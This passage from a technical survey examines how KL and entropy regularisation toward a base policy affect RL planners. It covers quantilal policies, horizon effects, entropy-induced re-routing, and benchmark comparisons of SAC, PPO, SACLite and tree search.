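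Part of this advantage comes from the larger total reward, which is now 20 instead of 1. If each correct action earns only 1/20, keeping the total at 1, the planner chooses correctly 62% of the time and averages 0.62. That is still far more than the 0.02 it averages when the whole reward comes at the end. With ten steps, however, the planner does better with a single final reward, averaging 0.96, than with a reward of 1/10 per step, averaging 0.73. A single reward can outweigh the KL penalty of the whole sequence when the sequence is short, but a small reward at each step only partly overcomes the penalty at that step. If the total reward stays fixed, the temperature therefore has to fall as the horizon grows, however the reward is divided between steps.

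### Limiting time in each state instead of whole plans

Neither kind of limit is very satisfactory for a long task. A third option is to limit how much more time the planner spends in any state than the base policy does. This ratio can stay small even when the ratio for whole plans is enormous. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an example with an odd number of states in a ring. One policy moves clockwise with probability ρ and otherwise anticlockwise, and a second policy has the two probabilities reversed. If ρ is 0.1, the second policy is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely to make a run of ten clockwise moves. Yet both policies spend equal time in every state in the long run, so the ratio for time in each state is 1. The paper is about estimating one policy's reward from another's data, where the enormous ratios for whole runs make the estimates very noisy.

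Vanessa Kosoy used a similar ratio to extend quantilizers to MDPs. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) considers a hidden penalty P(s) that depends only on the current state s, is never negative, and adds up over time with the same discount as the reward. The designer knows only that the base policy's average penalty is at most 1. A quantilal policy maximises the worst-case value, over all such penalties, of the average reward minus η times the average penalty, where η is a weight the designer chooses.

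Let Z_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and Z_b(s) the base policy's share. The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state where Z_π(s)/Z_b(s) is largest, so the planner maximises

Σ Z_π(s) R(s) − η · max Z_π(s)/Z_b(s).

The first term is its average reward and the second is η times its largest ratio over all states. A high η makes the planner stay close to the base policy, and an η of zero makes it greedy within the states that the base policy visits. If a planner could freely choose what share of its time to spend in each state, this would reduce to ordinary quantilization over states, but in a real task it has to reach a state before it can spend time there.

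The two ratios can differ greatly, as the electric van shows. Suppose the base policy is the coin toss and the hidden penalty depends on what the van does each day. If the van stays charged for ten days, ten deliveries in a row are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely under a policy of always delivering as under the coin toss. But at γ = 0.9, a van that always delivers spends 91.7% of its discounted time delivering, compared with 47.8% under the coin toss, a ratio of 1.92. The ratio for days spent flat is the same. Any penalty that adds up by day can therefore be at most 1.92 times the base policy's. At η = 0.2, always delivering guarantees about 0.53 a day (0.917 − 0.2 × 1.92), while the coin toss guarantees 0.28.

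Kosoy finds an exact quantilal policy by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and φ(s, a), the discounted share of time spent taking action a in state s. The constraints require that:

- the shares are never negative, add up to 1 and match the environment's transition probabilities;
- the planner spends no time in states that the base policy never visits;
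- for each remaining state, the guaranteed value is at most the average reward minus η times that state's ratio.

Maximising the guaranteed value gives the best shares, and dividing φ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a there. Solving this linear program takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, as does ordinary planning in a known MDP, so adding the limit does not make the problem fundamentally harder. However, the planner needs to know the transition probabilities and how often the base policy visits each state.

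The resulting policy is stationary, so its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. If the base policy is also stationary, the guaranteed value approaches a finite limit as γ approaches 1 and the horizon becomes infinite. For the van, always delivering has a ratio of 1.91 in this limit and guarantees about 0.53 a day, almost the same as with a ten-day horizon. There is no square-root decline, although any daily loss still adds up over time.

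The guarantee depends on the assumption about penalties. The disaster that takes ten particular choices violates this assumption if the state does not record how many of those choices the planner has made. Adding a counter to the state fixes this, because the base policy hardly ever reaches the final count, so the limit covers it. But recording more history makes the limit stricter. If the state records the entire history, each complete plan ends in its own state, so limiting the ratio for states is the same as limiting it for whole plans, and the square-root result returns when choices are independent. Including every earlier event therefore removes most of the gain on a long task, so a designer has to decide which ones might affect the harm.

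### KL penalties between successive policies

One line of research appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL regularisation helps more as the horizon gets longer. It considers a planner that learns from imperfect estimates, with a KL penalty on the difference between each new policy and the previous one. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) studies this penalty in value iteration, which applies Bellman backups repeatedly, with some error in each round.

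Let q_k be the estimate of the action values in round k and λ the weight of the KL penalty. By the exponential rule, each new policy is the previous one multiplied by exp(q_k/λ) and rescaled. Starting from a uniform policy and repeating this gives

π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ exp((q_0(s, a) + … + q_k(s, a))/λ).

The planner therefore chooses actions using the sum of all its past estimates. Overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out in this sum. An ordinary greedy planner uses only its latest estimate, so the errors in that estimate affect its choices in full.

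The upper bounds on the performance gap reflect this difference. Apart from a term for the starting point, they are

- greedy value iteration: 2γ/(1−γ)² times a weighted average of the sizes of the errors;
- value iteration with the KL penalty: 2/(1−γ) times the size of the average error.

The horizon is 1/(1−γ), so the greedy bound grows with the square of the horizon and the KL bound grows in proportion to it. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every error is 0.01 in the same direction, so none cancel. The greedy bound is then 198, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the largest possible return is 100. The KL bound is 2. If the errors are instead independent with mean zero, their average after 10,000 rounds is around 0.0001, and the KL bound falls to roughly 0.02. The greedy bound does not improve, because it depends only on the sizes of the errors.

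Vieillard and colleagues tested this on small random MDPs, sampling one transition for each state-action pair in every round. Greedy value iteration never converged to the optimal policy, but the KL-regularised version did.

The drawback is slower progress. With γ at 0.99 and a very small λ, the starting-point term in the KL bound is about 40,000/k after k rounds and needs 400,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. The corresponding greedy term is 20,000 × 0.99ᵏ, which falls to 0.1 in about 1,200 rounds. A larger λ slows the planner further.

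An entropy term does not have the same effect. When Vieillard and colleagues added entropy to the KL penalty, their bound on the distance from the entropy-regularised optimum again grew with the square of the horizon. With both terms, the planner uses a moving average that gradually forgets old estimates, so random errors shrink but never disappear. With entropy alone, they found no improvement over greedy value iteration in how errors build up. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) therefore leaves out entropy and studies a KL weight that can change from round to round. *StaQ* (2025) extends the analysis of the two terms together to policy iteration, which evaluates each policy more fully before improving it.

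Later work used this averaging to bound the number of samples a learner needs. In *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022) considered a learner that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. They proved that value iteration with both penalties finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of samples proportional to H³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is now the horizon 1/(1−γ). No method can improve on this power of H. Ordinary Q-learning needs a number of samples proportional to H⁴/ε² even to estimate the action values to the same accuracy, which is about 100 times as many at a horizon of 100 if the constants are similar.

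In their main analysis, Kozuno and colleagues let the weights of both penalties go to zero while keeping their ratio fixed. The final policy is then greedy with respect to a weighted sum of past estimates, so the benefit comes from averaging rather than from choosing actions softly. The result also holds only for small ε. At a horizon of 100, the guarantee for the last policy requires ε to be at most 0.01. Methods that build a model from the samples and plan greedily in it achieve the same H³ rate over a wider range of ε, so regularisation is not the only efficient way to handle a long horizon.

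A penalty measured from a fixed base policy does not change the power of H in this way. Liu proves that when N, the number of samples of each action in each state, is large, a learner's shortfall from the regularised optimum scales as H³/(τN), the same power of H as in the unregularised problem. The power is this high because a plan can pass through the same state about H times, and a single error in the model of that state then affects the plan's value on every visit. In Liu's simulations with such loops, the shortfall grew as H^3.02 for horizons between 20 and 320. When Liu unrolled the loops so that no state could occur twice, the calculated shortfall grew only as H^2.06.

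A moving reference policy also removes both the lasting performance loss from softening and the protection it gives, because the planner gets greedier each time it adopts a new base. This can happen quickly. In the 20-step chain at τ = 0.1, the planner succeeds 2.1% of the time with a uniform base policy. If the resulting policy becomes the new base and the planner solves the problem again at the same temperature, it succeeds 99.8% of the time.

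## Which tasks make softening expensive?

Softening can reduce expected performance far more on one task than on another of the same length. The loss is small if the planner's mistakes are rare or do little harm, but large if success requires precise choices or if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows.

Müller and Cayci use a standard identity that separates how often a planner makes mistakes from how much each mistake loses. The performance gap is the expected discounted number of times the planner chooses each suboptimal action, multiplied by what that action loses if the planner acts optimally afterwards, summed over all states and actions. For example, the coin-tossing van makes an expected discounted total of 4.785 unnecessary top-ups, and each loses 0.917, which gives the gap of 4.39 found earlier.

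### Five properties that change the gap

The first property is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. With a wider gap, each mistake loses more value, but a softened planner is less likely to make one. The probability of a mistake falls exponentially as the gap grows, so the second effect eventually outweighs the first, and the expected loss is largest at an intermediate gap.

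The position of that peak depends on how often the base policy chooses the best action. In the table, one action is better than all the others by the gap shown, and the gap and expected loss are both in units of the temperature τ.

| Action gap | Loss if the base policy chooses best half the time | Loss if it does so once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 4.35 |
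| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.000005 | 0.005 |

In a single choice between two actions, the expected loss from softening is at most 0.28τ if the base policy gives both actions equal probability. The loss can reach 4.4τ if the base policy gives the better action a probability of only one in a thousand, and it peaks when that action is worth about 5.4τ more than the other.

The number of poor alternatives matters under a uniform base policy because each one gets the same probability as the best action. Going from one poor alternative to 999 moves the planner from the middle column to the right-hand one. But if the base policy chooses the best action half the time, a thousand poor alternatives reduce expected performance no more than one does. An entropy-regularised planner can't benefit from a skilled base policy in this way, since its base policy is always uniform. Müller and Cayci's lower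 bound on the performance gap also includes the base policy's probability of choosing a suboptimal action as a factor, so a better base policy lowers the bound even when the action gap stays the same.

A quantilizer, by contrast, uses only the ranking of the actions, so a wider action gap doesn't make it less likely to choose a poor one. Its loss therefore grows in proportion to the gap, unless the base policy chooses the best action with probability at least q.

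A planner loses more reward per mistake when its mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a 100-step task gives a reward of 1 per step and the planner makes a mistake at each step with probability 0.01. If a mistake loses only that step's reward, the planner loses 1 on average. If a mistake ends the task, the planner loses about 37 on average. A softened planner, unlike one with a fixed error rate, can partly compensate, because a mistake that ends the task early also has a large action gap and so becomes less likely.

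The last property is precision, the share of available actions that work. With several controls, their individual shares multiply. If each of a drone's four rotors must be within the right tenth of its range, a uniform base policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. By the earlier rule for rare good actions, the softened planner then finds the right setting only if τ is below about 1/9 of the reward at stake. For a robot with eight joints and the same tolerance, τ must be below about 1/18 of that reward.

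### A path beside a cliff

A walker must reach a goal by either a 10-step path along the edge of a cliff or a safe 14-step detour. Each step adds 1 to the walker's penalty, and a fall adds another 100 and ends the walk. A greedy planner never steps off the edge, so it takes the short path and gets a penalty of 10.

Now suppose the planner's own random choices make it slip with probability 0.01 at each step. If it plans as though it never slipped, it still takes the cliff path and falls 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Its expected cost is then 9.56 for falls plus 9.56 for steps, or about 19.1. If it allows for its own slips, it takes the detour, and its cost is 14.

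| Planner | Route | Expected cost | Performance gap | Gap if the slips stop but the route stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, never slips | Cliff | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Slips, but ignores this when planning | Cliff | 19.1 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Slips, and allows for it | Detour | 14 | 4 | 4 |

The second planner loses 9.1 through slips, and the third loses 4 through re-routing. Re-routing is better here, as it is at any slip rate above about 0.43% per step. But the second planner can recover all 9.1 by acting without randomness, whereas the third must replan its route to recover the 4.

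The performance gap also depends on what causes the slips. If the cause is ice on the path, the greedy planner would slip too, so it takes the detour and incurs a penalty of 14. The third planner then has no performance gap.

A KL-regularised planner doesn't have a fixed slip rate. Suppose its base policy picks either route with equal probability and, at each step along the edge, walks on or steps off with equal probability. On the detour, both actions at each step are safe. Staying on the cliff path then incurs a KL penalty of τ log 2 at each of the ten steps, while the detour incurs none.

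| τ | Probability of taking the cliff path | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost 1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.80 |

At τ = 1, the planner would fall less than once in 10³⁰ walks along the cliff, because a fall is so much worse than walking on. It still takes the detour, since ten steps of precise control would add 6.9 in KL penalties, while the detour adds only 4 steps. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from the detour, and counting falls would not reveal it.

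An entropy bonus makes the re-routing worse. The planner can choose freely between two safe actions at each of the detour's 14 steps, so it receives τ log 2 per step and collects more bonuses on the longer route. At τ = 0.5 it takes the detour 85% of the time, compared with 26% under the KL penalty. Above τ = 1.44 the bonus for a step exceeds the reward lost by taking it, so the planner would gain by making the detour even longer.

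### When entropy misleads a planner

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies the same kind of re-routing. In its toy task, the planner twice picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every second number loses 1.

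The best plan earns a reward of 1, but an entropy-regularised planner at τ = 1 assigns a higher value to the bad state. The entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the width of its range. In the good state the useful range has width 0.2, so the value is 1 + log 0.2, or −0.61. In the bad state the whole range, of width 2, is usable, so the value is −1 + log 2, or −0.31. Choosing from the narrower range reduces entropy by log 10, about 2.3, which is more than the reward difference of 2. After discounting at γ = 0.99, Zhang and colleagues get −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one.

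Two standard algorithms learned opposite behaviour on this task. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds an entropy bonus, went to the bad state almost every time, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), run here without one, learned to go to the good state. SAC's failure is larger than its objective alone explains. With the values above, the exact softened policy would still choose the good state 43% of the time and then almost always earn the reward there. SAC's learned policy was a single bell curve over actions, and it settled on the wrong half of the range.

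The general construction adds similar traps to any task with continuous actions. Before each state that can follow a chosen decision, Zhang and colleagues insert a new state whose action range has two parts. One part leads to the original next state, and the other ends the task. By adjusting the widths of the two parts and the final reward, they can give the new state any softened value. They can therefore make the softened planner follow any policy at the earlier decision, while a greedy planner's best policy on the original states stays the same. If they do this at every state, the softened optimum can earn as little as the worst policy in the original task, even with unlimited training.

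The result is consistent with the upper bound on the gap in terms of τ and KL divergence. Narrower useful ranges increase the optimal policy's KL divergence from a uniform base, so the bound grows as the traps get worse. In the toy task, that divergence is about 3 and the actual gap at τ = 1 is about 1.1. At τ = 0.2, a temperature Zhang and colleagues use in their larger experiments, the exact softened policy would choose the good state 99.95% of the time. But they point out that scaling the rewards down with τ brings the trap back at any temperature. The construction proves that such tasks exist, but we need experiments to find out whether ordinary control problems resemble them.

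They compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks, using five random seeds. SAC did worse on three that demand accurate control:

- Vehicle, which steers a car along a path at high speed;
- Quadrotor, which sets the speeds of four rotors to follow a path;
- Opencat, which controls the eight joints of a four-legged robot.

SAC did better at balancing a two-link arm (Acrobot), going round a wall (Obstacle2D) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper).

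The quadrotor task gives the most direct evidence about precision, because it was also tested in a simplified version. SAC learned to fly the path when two of the rotors were fixed and it controlled only thrust and pitch. It always failed when it had to control all four rotors, while PPO succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues plot PPO's results as learning curves. For the entropy-regularised algorithms they also report mean final scores, with standard deviations:

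| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, τ adjusted automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

AdaEnt is a test of this explanation. It learns two sets of action values, one with future entropy bonuses and one without, and uses the second in states where the two differ too much. The planner still gets a bonus for randomness in its current action, so the change mainly stops future bonuses from re-routing it. AdaEnt roughly halved SAC's performance loss on Quadrotor and cut it by 38% on Vehicle. Vehicle scores vary so much between runs that chance could explain the improvement there, but AdaEnt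 also improved soft Q-learning on both tasks.

The learned values also fit the explanation. In one Vehicle state, the car is about to leave the path. The plain values favour a small set of actions that brake and steer back. The softened values favour a broad region in which the car drives further away, because the states it reaches allow many equally poor actions and so receive large entropy bonuses. Once the car is far off the path, it can't recover. The task therefore requires precision and allows irreversible errors.

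The comparison between SAC and PPO is weaker evidence about entropy than the AdaEnt results. SAC reuses old experience and learns action values, whereas PPO learns from recent experience, and these differences may also contribute to the results. Entropy also helped in Obstacle2D. PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving towards it earned an immediate reward and its policy became less random before it found a way round. SAC kept exploring and passed the wall. So a learning algorithm can gain from softness during training even when its softened objective would lower its final reward.

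### How far ahead a planner must look

Another measure of difficulty is how much planning a task needs beyond knowing what random behaviour would earn. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces BRIDGE, a dataset built to study this. It contains 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid mazes. The tasks have 3 to 18 actions and last 10 to 200 steps. The researchers listed every state and transition, tens of millions in the largest tasks, to calculate the optimal policies exactly.

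Always taking the action with the highest Q, calculated for a policy that acts uniformly at random, was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks (67%). PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 77% of those tasks, compared with 29% of the others.

The effective horizon extends this idea to tasks that need more lookahead. It comes from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy:

1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
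2. After each sequence, act at random until the end, and repeat this m times to estimate the average return.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence, then start again from the next state.

With |A| actions and T steps, this takes about T²|A|ᵏm simulated steps. The effective horizon H is k plus the logarithm of m to base |A|, for the k and m that need the fewest simulated steps to find an optimal policy at least half the time. The total is then about T²|A|ᴴ. If only one sequence of actions gives a reward, H is about as large as T. If every correct action gives a reward of 1, H is close to 1, even if the task gives all those rewards at the end. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that H is at most 10.2. Across BRIDGE, the amount of experience predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for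 a worst-case bound.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, adding a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, one greedy improvement on the random policy now covered at least 95% of the distance from the worst return to the best. Many of the other tasks needed only two to five steps of lookahead.

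*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye et al., 2025) proves that one greedy improvement on the random policy is always optimal when transitions are deterministic, each sequence of actions leads to its own state, and the only reward is for success at the end. In such tasks, the random policy's Q for an action is the probability of success if every later action is random. This is positive whenever success is still possible, so the action with the highest Q never leads to a dead end. These conditions hold when a language model writes an answer that a program marks right or wrong.

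### What this means for planners held near a base policy

These results imply that a planner close to a random base policy often gives the best action the highest probability but doesn't choose it reliably. At a very high temperature, a KL-regularised planner's action values approach those of its base policy. If the base is uniform, the planner's most probable action is the one with the highest random-policy Q. Always taking that action would be optimal in the 104 BRIDGE tasks, although the planner would act almost at random if it sampled its actions. In the 20-step chain discussed earlier, sampling rarely succeeds at τ = 0.1, but always taking the most probable action succeeds every time.

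He and colleagues also sample actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with the random policy's Q. In their small example, the planner chooses three letters from A, B, C and D, and four of the 64 possible sequences are correct. Each first letter begins one correct sequence, so all four have the same Q. The right second letter has a Q of only 1/4, because a random third letter would usually be wrong. By their formula, a temperature of 0.1 gives the right second letter 80% of the time and the right third letter 99.99% of the time. Nearly all of the loss comes from the second letter, where the temperature is large relative to the differences in Q. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 raises overall success to 98%.

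The cliff is an exception to the rule that values computed under random behaviour favour the right choice. A walker who steps off the edge half the time almost always falls, so under the random policy the cliff path has an expected cost of about 102, compared with 14 for the detour. One greedy improvement therefore chooses the detour, missing the optimum of 10. Even a planner that looked nine steps along the edge would expect a cost of 60, because the last step would still be random. The short route looks better only when the planner looks ahead to the end of the path. When a good plan passes close to irreversible errors, an error-prone base policy can make it look worse than a mediocre alternative.

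BRIDGE doesn't measure how much return a bounded planner would get. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a complete greedy improvement, while a quantilizer or softened planner makes only part of it. Their main test also uses a random base policy, whereas safety proposals usually start from competent human behaviour. They recalculated the effective horizon using pre-trained policies for 82 tasks, and they report that it predicted how much those policies changed the experience PPO needed. But this result is about learning speed, not performance under a fixed limit. The tasks also have discrete actions, so they don't test the precise continuous control on which SAC failed.

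### What a designer can estimate in advance

The base policy's chance of success is the easiest property to estimate, provided that someone can recognise a good outcome. A designer can sample the base policy in a simulator or count successes in existing records. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3% (the usual 95% limit is three divided by the number of attempts). This may still be too imprecise for setting q, because the difference between a success rate of 0.2% and one of zero matters a great deal for a quantilizer.

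A designer can also measure precision in a simulator by changing each control gradually and recording how far it moves before performance drops. The test has to include combinations of errors, since a quadrotor that tolerates a small error in any one rotor may not tolerate errors of that size in all four at once. The number of available actions is usually known, but counting the poor ones requires knowing their values.

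*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates the reward lost to errors that are hard to undo by replacing n consecutive actions of a trained agent with random ones and measuring the fall in discounted reward over a much longer period. The method repeats this until the average is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value. It then links the results to a measure that the agent can calculate as it runs, without simulating the future. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions the agent can take before the chance of losing more than a chosen amount of reward reaches 5%.

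*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider. The 5% of decisions with the lowest safety margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. If other tasks are similar, a designer could lower the temperature only in such states and keep the planner soft elsewhere. But the test used uniformly random actions, which lead to serious mistakes more often than a softened planner does. It also measured the damage from mistaken actions, so it would miss the performance a planner loses by taking a longer route to avoid precise control.

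The action gap is the hardest of the five to estimate, since knowing it exactly usually means solving the task. Small gaps also take a lot of data to estimate. In Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues' formula, halving a related gap quadruples the number of samples. When returns vary by about 1 between runs, distinguishing two actions whose expected returns differ by 0.01 takes tens of thousands of runs for each action. The smallest gap in the task may also be in a state that the designer never samples.

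A designer with a good simulator can avoid some of these difficulties by running the planner at several temperatures. The earlier test for random execution, which compares sampled actions with the most probable ones, doesn't reveal re-routing. To detect re-routing, the designer also needs to plan again at a much lower temperature and compare the routes.

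## What do benchmarks show about entropy-regularised and greedy planners?

Learners trained with an entropy bonus often match or beat greedy ones on standard benchmarks when scored on the task's own reward, although the bonus biases their objective. The advantage seems to come mainly from better learning. In several studies, these scores rose when researchers removed entropy from the learner's estimates of future reward without changing the rest of the algorithm.

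### Soft actor-critic and its deterministic rivals

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains two neural networks together. The critic estimates each action's long-run value, including future entropy bonuses. The actor is the policy, which learns to favour highly valued actions while staying random. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compared SAC with DDPG and TD3, which learn deterministic policies, and with PPO and soft Q-learning. The tasks involved controlling simulated robots, including a humanoid with 21 controls, and each method had five training runs with different random seeds.

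SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones, in both learning speed and final score. DDPG made no progress on the four-legged robot task or either of the two humanoid tasks.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. SAC differs from PPO in the ways noted earlier and, unlike DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. In the tests, SAC always took its policy's mean action, and DDPG and PPO ran without exploration noise. The results therefore show that entropy helped SAC learn good policies, or at least didn't prevent SAC from learning them, but they leave out most of the loss from acting at random.

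A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of softness. Haarnoja and colleagues built a deterministic version of SAC with no entropy term and a fixed amount of exploration noise. Over five runs each on the humanoid task, the original gave consistent results, while the deterministic version varied greatly from seed to seed. Because the two versions differed in how they explored as well as in their objectives, the comparison doesn't fully isolate softness.

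They also varied the temperature by rescaling the rewards on the four-legged task. At high temperatures, the policy became almost uniform and scored badly. At low temperatures, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and stuck with a poor solution. The best scores came from a temperature in between.

The poor result at low temperatures must come from learning, because lowering the temperature never reduces the plain reward earned by a planner that solves its softened problem exactly. A benchmark where a moderate temperature scores best therefore measures both the loss from softening and the effect of temperature on learning.

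### Running the same policy with and without randomness

Running one trained policy both greedily and with sampled actions isolates the loss from random execution, which is the easiest of the three sources of loss to measure. On the four-legged task, Haarnoja and colleagues generally got higher returns from SAC's mean action than from sampled actions. They note that the mean action may not be the best one for plain reward, because the policy learned it under the softened objective.

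*Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies* (2019) found that switching PPO from sampled to deterministic actions did not lower the score.

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) varied the randomness directly, training simple linear controllers for three simulated robots with Gaussian noise at variances from 0.01 to 100. One algorithm added the noise to the actions, and another, PGPE, added it to the controller's parameters. Each run had 2,000 updates, with 100 attempts at the task per update, and the results cover five runs.

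The gap between noisy and noise-free execution grew with the variance. But PGPE's best noise-free controller came from training with a variance of 10 on the swimming robot and 1 on the other two, not with the lowest variance. Neither algorithm's objective included an entropy bonus, so the benefit came from the noise itself.

A designer who needs randomness only for learning can switch it off afterwards and avoid this loss, but a planner that stays softened for safety has to keep its randomness in use. Scores from mean actions, such as SAC's, therefore understate how much performance it gives up.

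### Entropy in the policy and entropy in the values

SAC uses entropy in both the actor and the critic, with different effects on performance. The actor's entropy term makes the current choice more random. The critic's term adds entropy bonuses from future states to the action values, which causes the re-routing described earlier.

In the two-depot example at τ = 1, the planner averages 9.25 because the future bonus makes it usually choose depot B. If it still chooses softly but its values leave out that bonus, it goes to the better depot, A, 73% of the time and averages 9.73. Always taking its most probable action then earns 10, compared with 9 when its values include the bonus.

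In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) tested this change on SAC. SACLite removes the critic's entropy term but keeps the actor's. SACZero keeps the critic's bonuses but subtracts their running average. In the tasks below, each method had nine seeds and everything else stayed the same, so these tests isolate the effect of future entropy bonuses much better than a comparison between SAC and DDPG.

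Their simplest task is a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, which ends the episode. At each step it picks a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of at least 0.8 move it to the right. An agent that picks at random would need about 9,200 steps on average to finish, but the limit is 50.

Choosing between two actions at random has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. At a temperature of 0.2, this gives a bonus of 0.14 per step. After subtracting the loss of 0.05, the agent gains 0.09 for each step it delays finishing. The temperature would have to be under about 0.07 for the loss to exceed the bonus. In the experiment, SAC with a fixed temperature of 0.2 made almost no progress, while SACLite and SACZero learned to reach the end. SAC eventually succeeded when it could adjust its temperature, but it needed more experience.

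The problem depended on the episode finishing. When Yu and colleagues let the agent stay at the right end and keep collecting bonuses there, all three methods learned the best behaviour.

A simulated two-legged robot had a similar problem. It could earn 300 by walking to a distant point and lost 100 if it fell. SAC started with a temperature of 1, and in one case the robot learned to do the splits and stay there until the time limit, collecting entropy bonuses. It was still doing this after two million steps, when the bonus had become very small. So lowering the temperature during training may not quickly undo a habit learned at a higher one.

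SACLite performed best on both versions of the walking task. On the version with pits, stairs and other obstacles, it also beat SACZero, so the bonuses reduced performance even with their average removed. Across a larger set of control tasks, Yu and colleagues report that SACLite was roughly equal to or better than SAC in both performance and robustness.

They also mention two earlier comparisons with less clear results. In one, on six Atari games, including future bonuses gave the same or possibly better results. In the other, it helped only at some settings of a pole-balancing task and gave no significant benefit on the Atari game Asterix.

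*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) reports a larger Atari test. The version of SAC for discrete actions performs poorly on Atari. The researchers removed only the critic's entropy, keeping the actor's entropy term and the automatic temperature adjustment, and performance improved substantially over 20 games with five seeds each. This supports the same explanation as AdaEnt, the method described earlier that ignores future bonuses in some states.

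These tests measure only part of the effect of softness, the part due to future bonuses, because the actor still favours randomness in every version. Removing the critic's bonuses also removes the guarantee of a single solution, because it gives the Boltzmann backup, which can have more than one. Asad and colleagues prove convergence for a tabular version that also penalises large changes from the previous policy.

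### Why a biased objective can produce a better policy

A softened learner can outscore a greedy one if it corrects mistakes the greedy learner never discovers. Suppose the delivery firm is learning which of two schedules is better. The first is worth 8 a day and the second 9, but the second had a bad first day, so the firm estimates its value at 6.

A greedy learner always runs the first schedule and loses 1 a day. A softened learner at τ = 1 tries the second schedule about 12% of the time at first, so its estimate of that schedule's value gradually rises to 9. It then runs the second schedule 73% of the time and loses 0.27 a day. If the firm then stops the random choices, the loss disappears.

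Randomness can also make the policy easier to improve. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the rule for ordinary policy-gradient training. An action's score before rescaling, called its logit, changes by

learning rate × π(a|s) × A(s, a).

The logit of an action with probability 0.001 changes 100 times more slowly than that of an equally good action with probability 0.1. A nearly deterministic policy therefore shifts slowly toward a better action, even when the estimate of that action's advantage is exact. An entropy bonus counteracts this by keeping probabilities away from zero.

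Neither benefit requires an entropy bonus, since a learner can explore in other ways or use a different update rule. Asad and colleagues tested several other actor updates on Atari, and these still scored well without entropy regularisation or an explicit exploration method. Whether entropy improves a benchmark score therefore depends partly on the weaknesses of the algorithm it is added to.

### A tree search that converges on the wrong action

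Tree search makes it easier to separate exploration from the final choice, because the planner explores in a simulator before it acts. Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulated trials from the current state, records the results in a tree of possible futures, and recommends an action when time runs out. Painter and colleagues measure its loss by simple regret, which is how far the recommended policy's expected performance falls short of the optimal policy's. This measure excludes reward lost during the simulated trials.

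The standard version, UCT, tries the action with the highest sum of average return and a bonus that favours rarely tried actions. Maximum-entropy tree search (MENTS), which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2019, samples actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their softened values. It combines these values with a log-sum-exp and recommends the action with the highest softened value. This recommendation is deterministic, so any loss that remains after a very long search comes from the softened objective.

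*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain of ten states to show what can go wrong. In each state, the planner can go left and stop or go right and continue. Going left earns a reward of 0.9 in the first state, 0.8 in the second and so on, down to 0 in the tenth. Going right from the tenth state earns 1, so the best plan is to go right every time.

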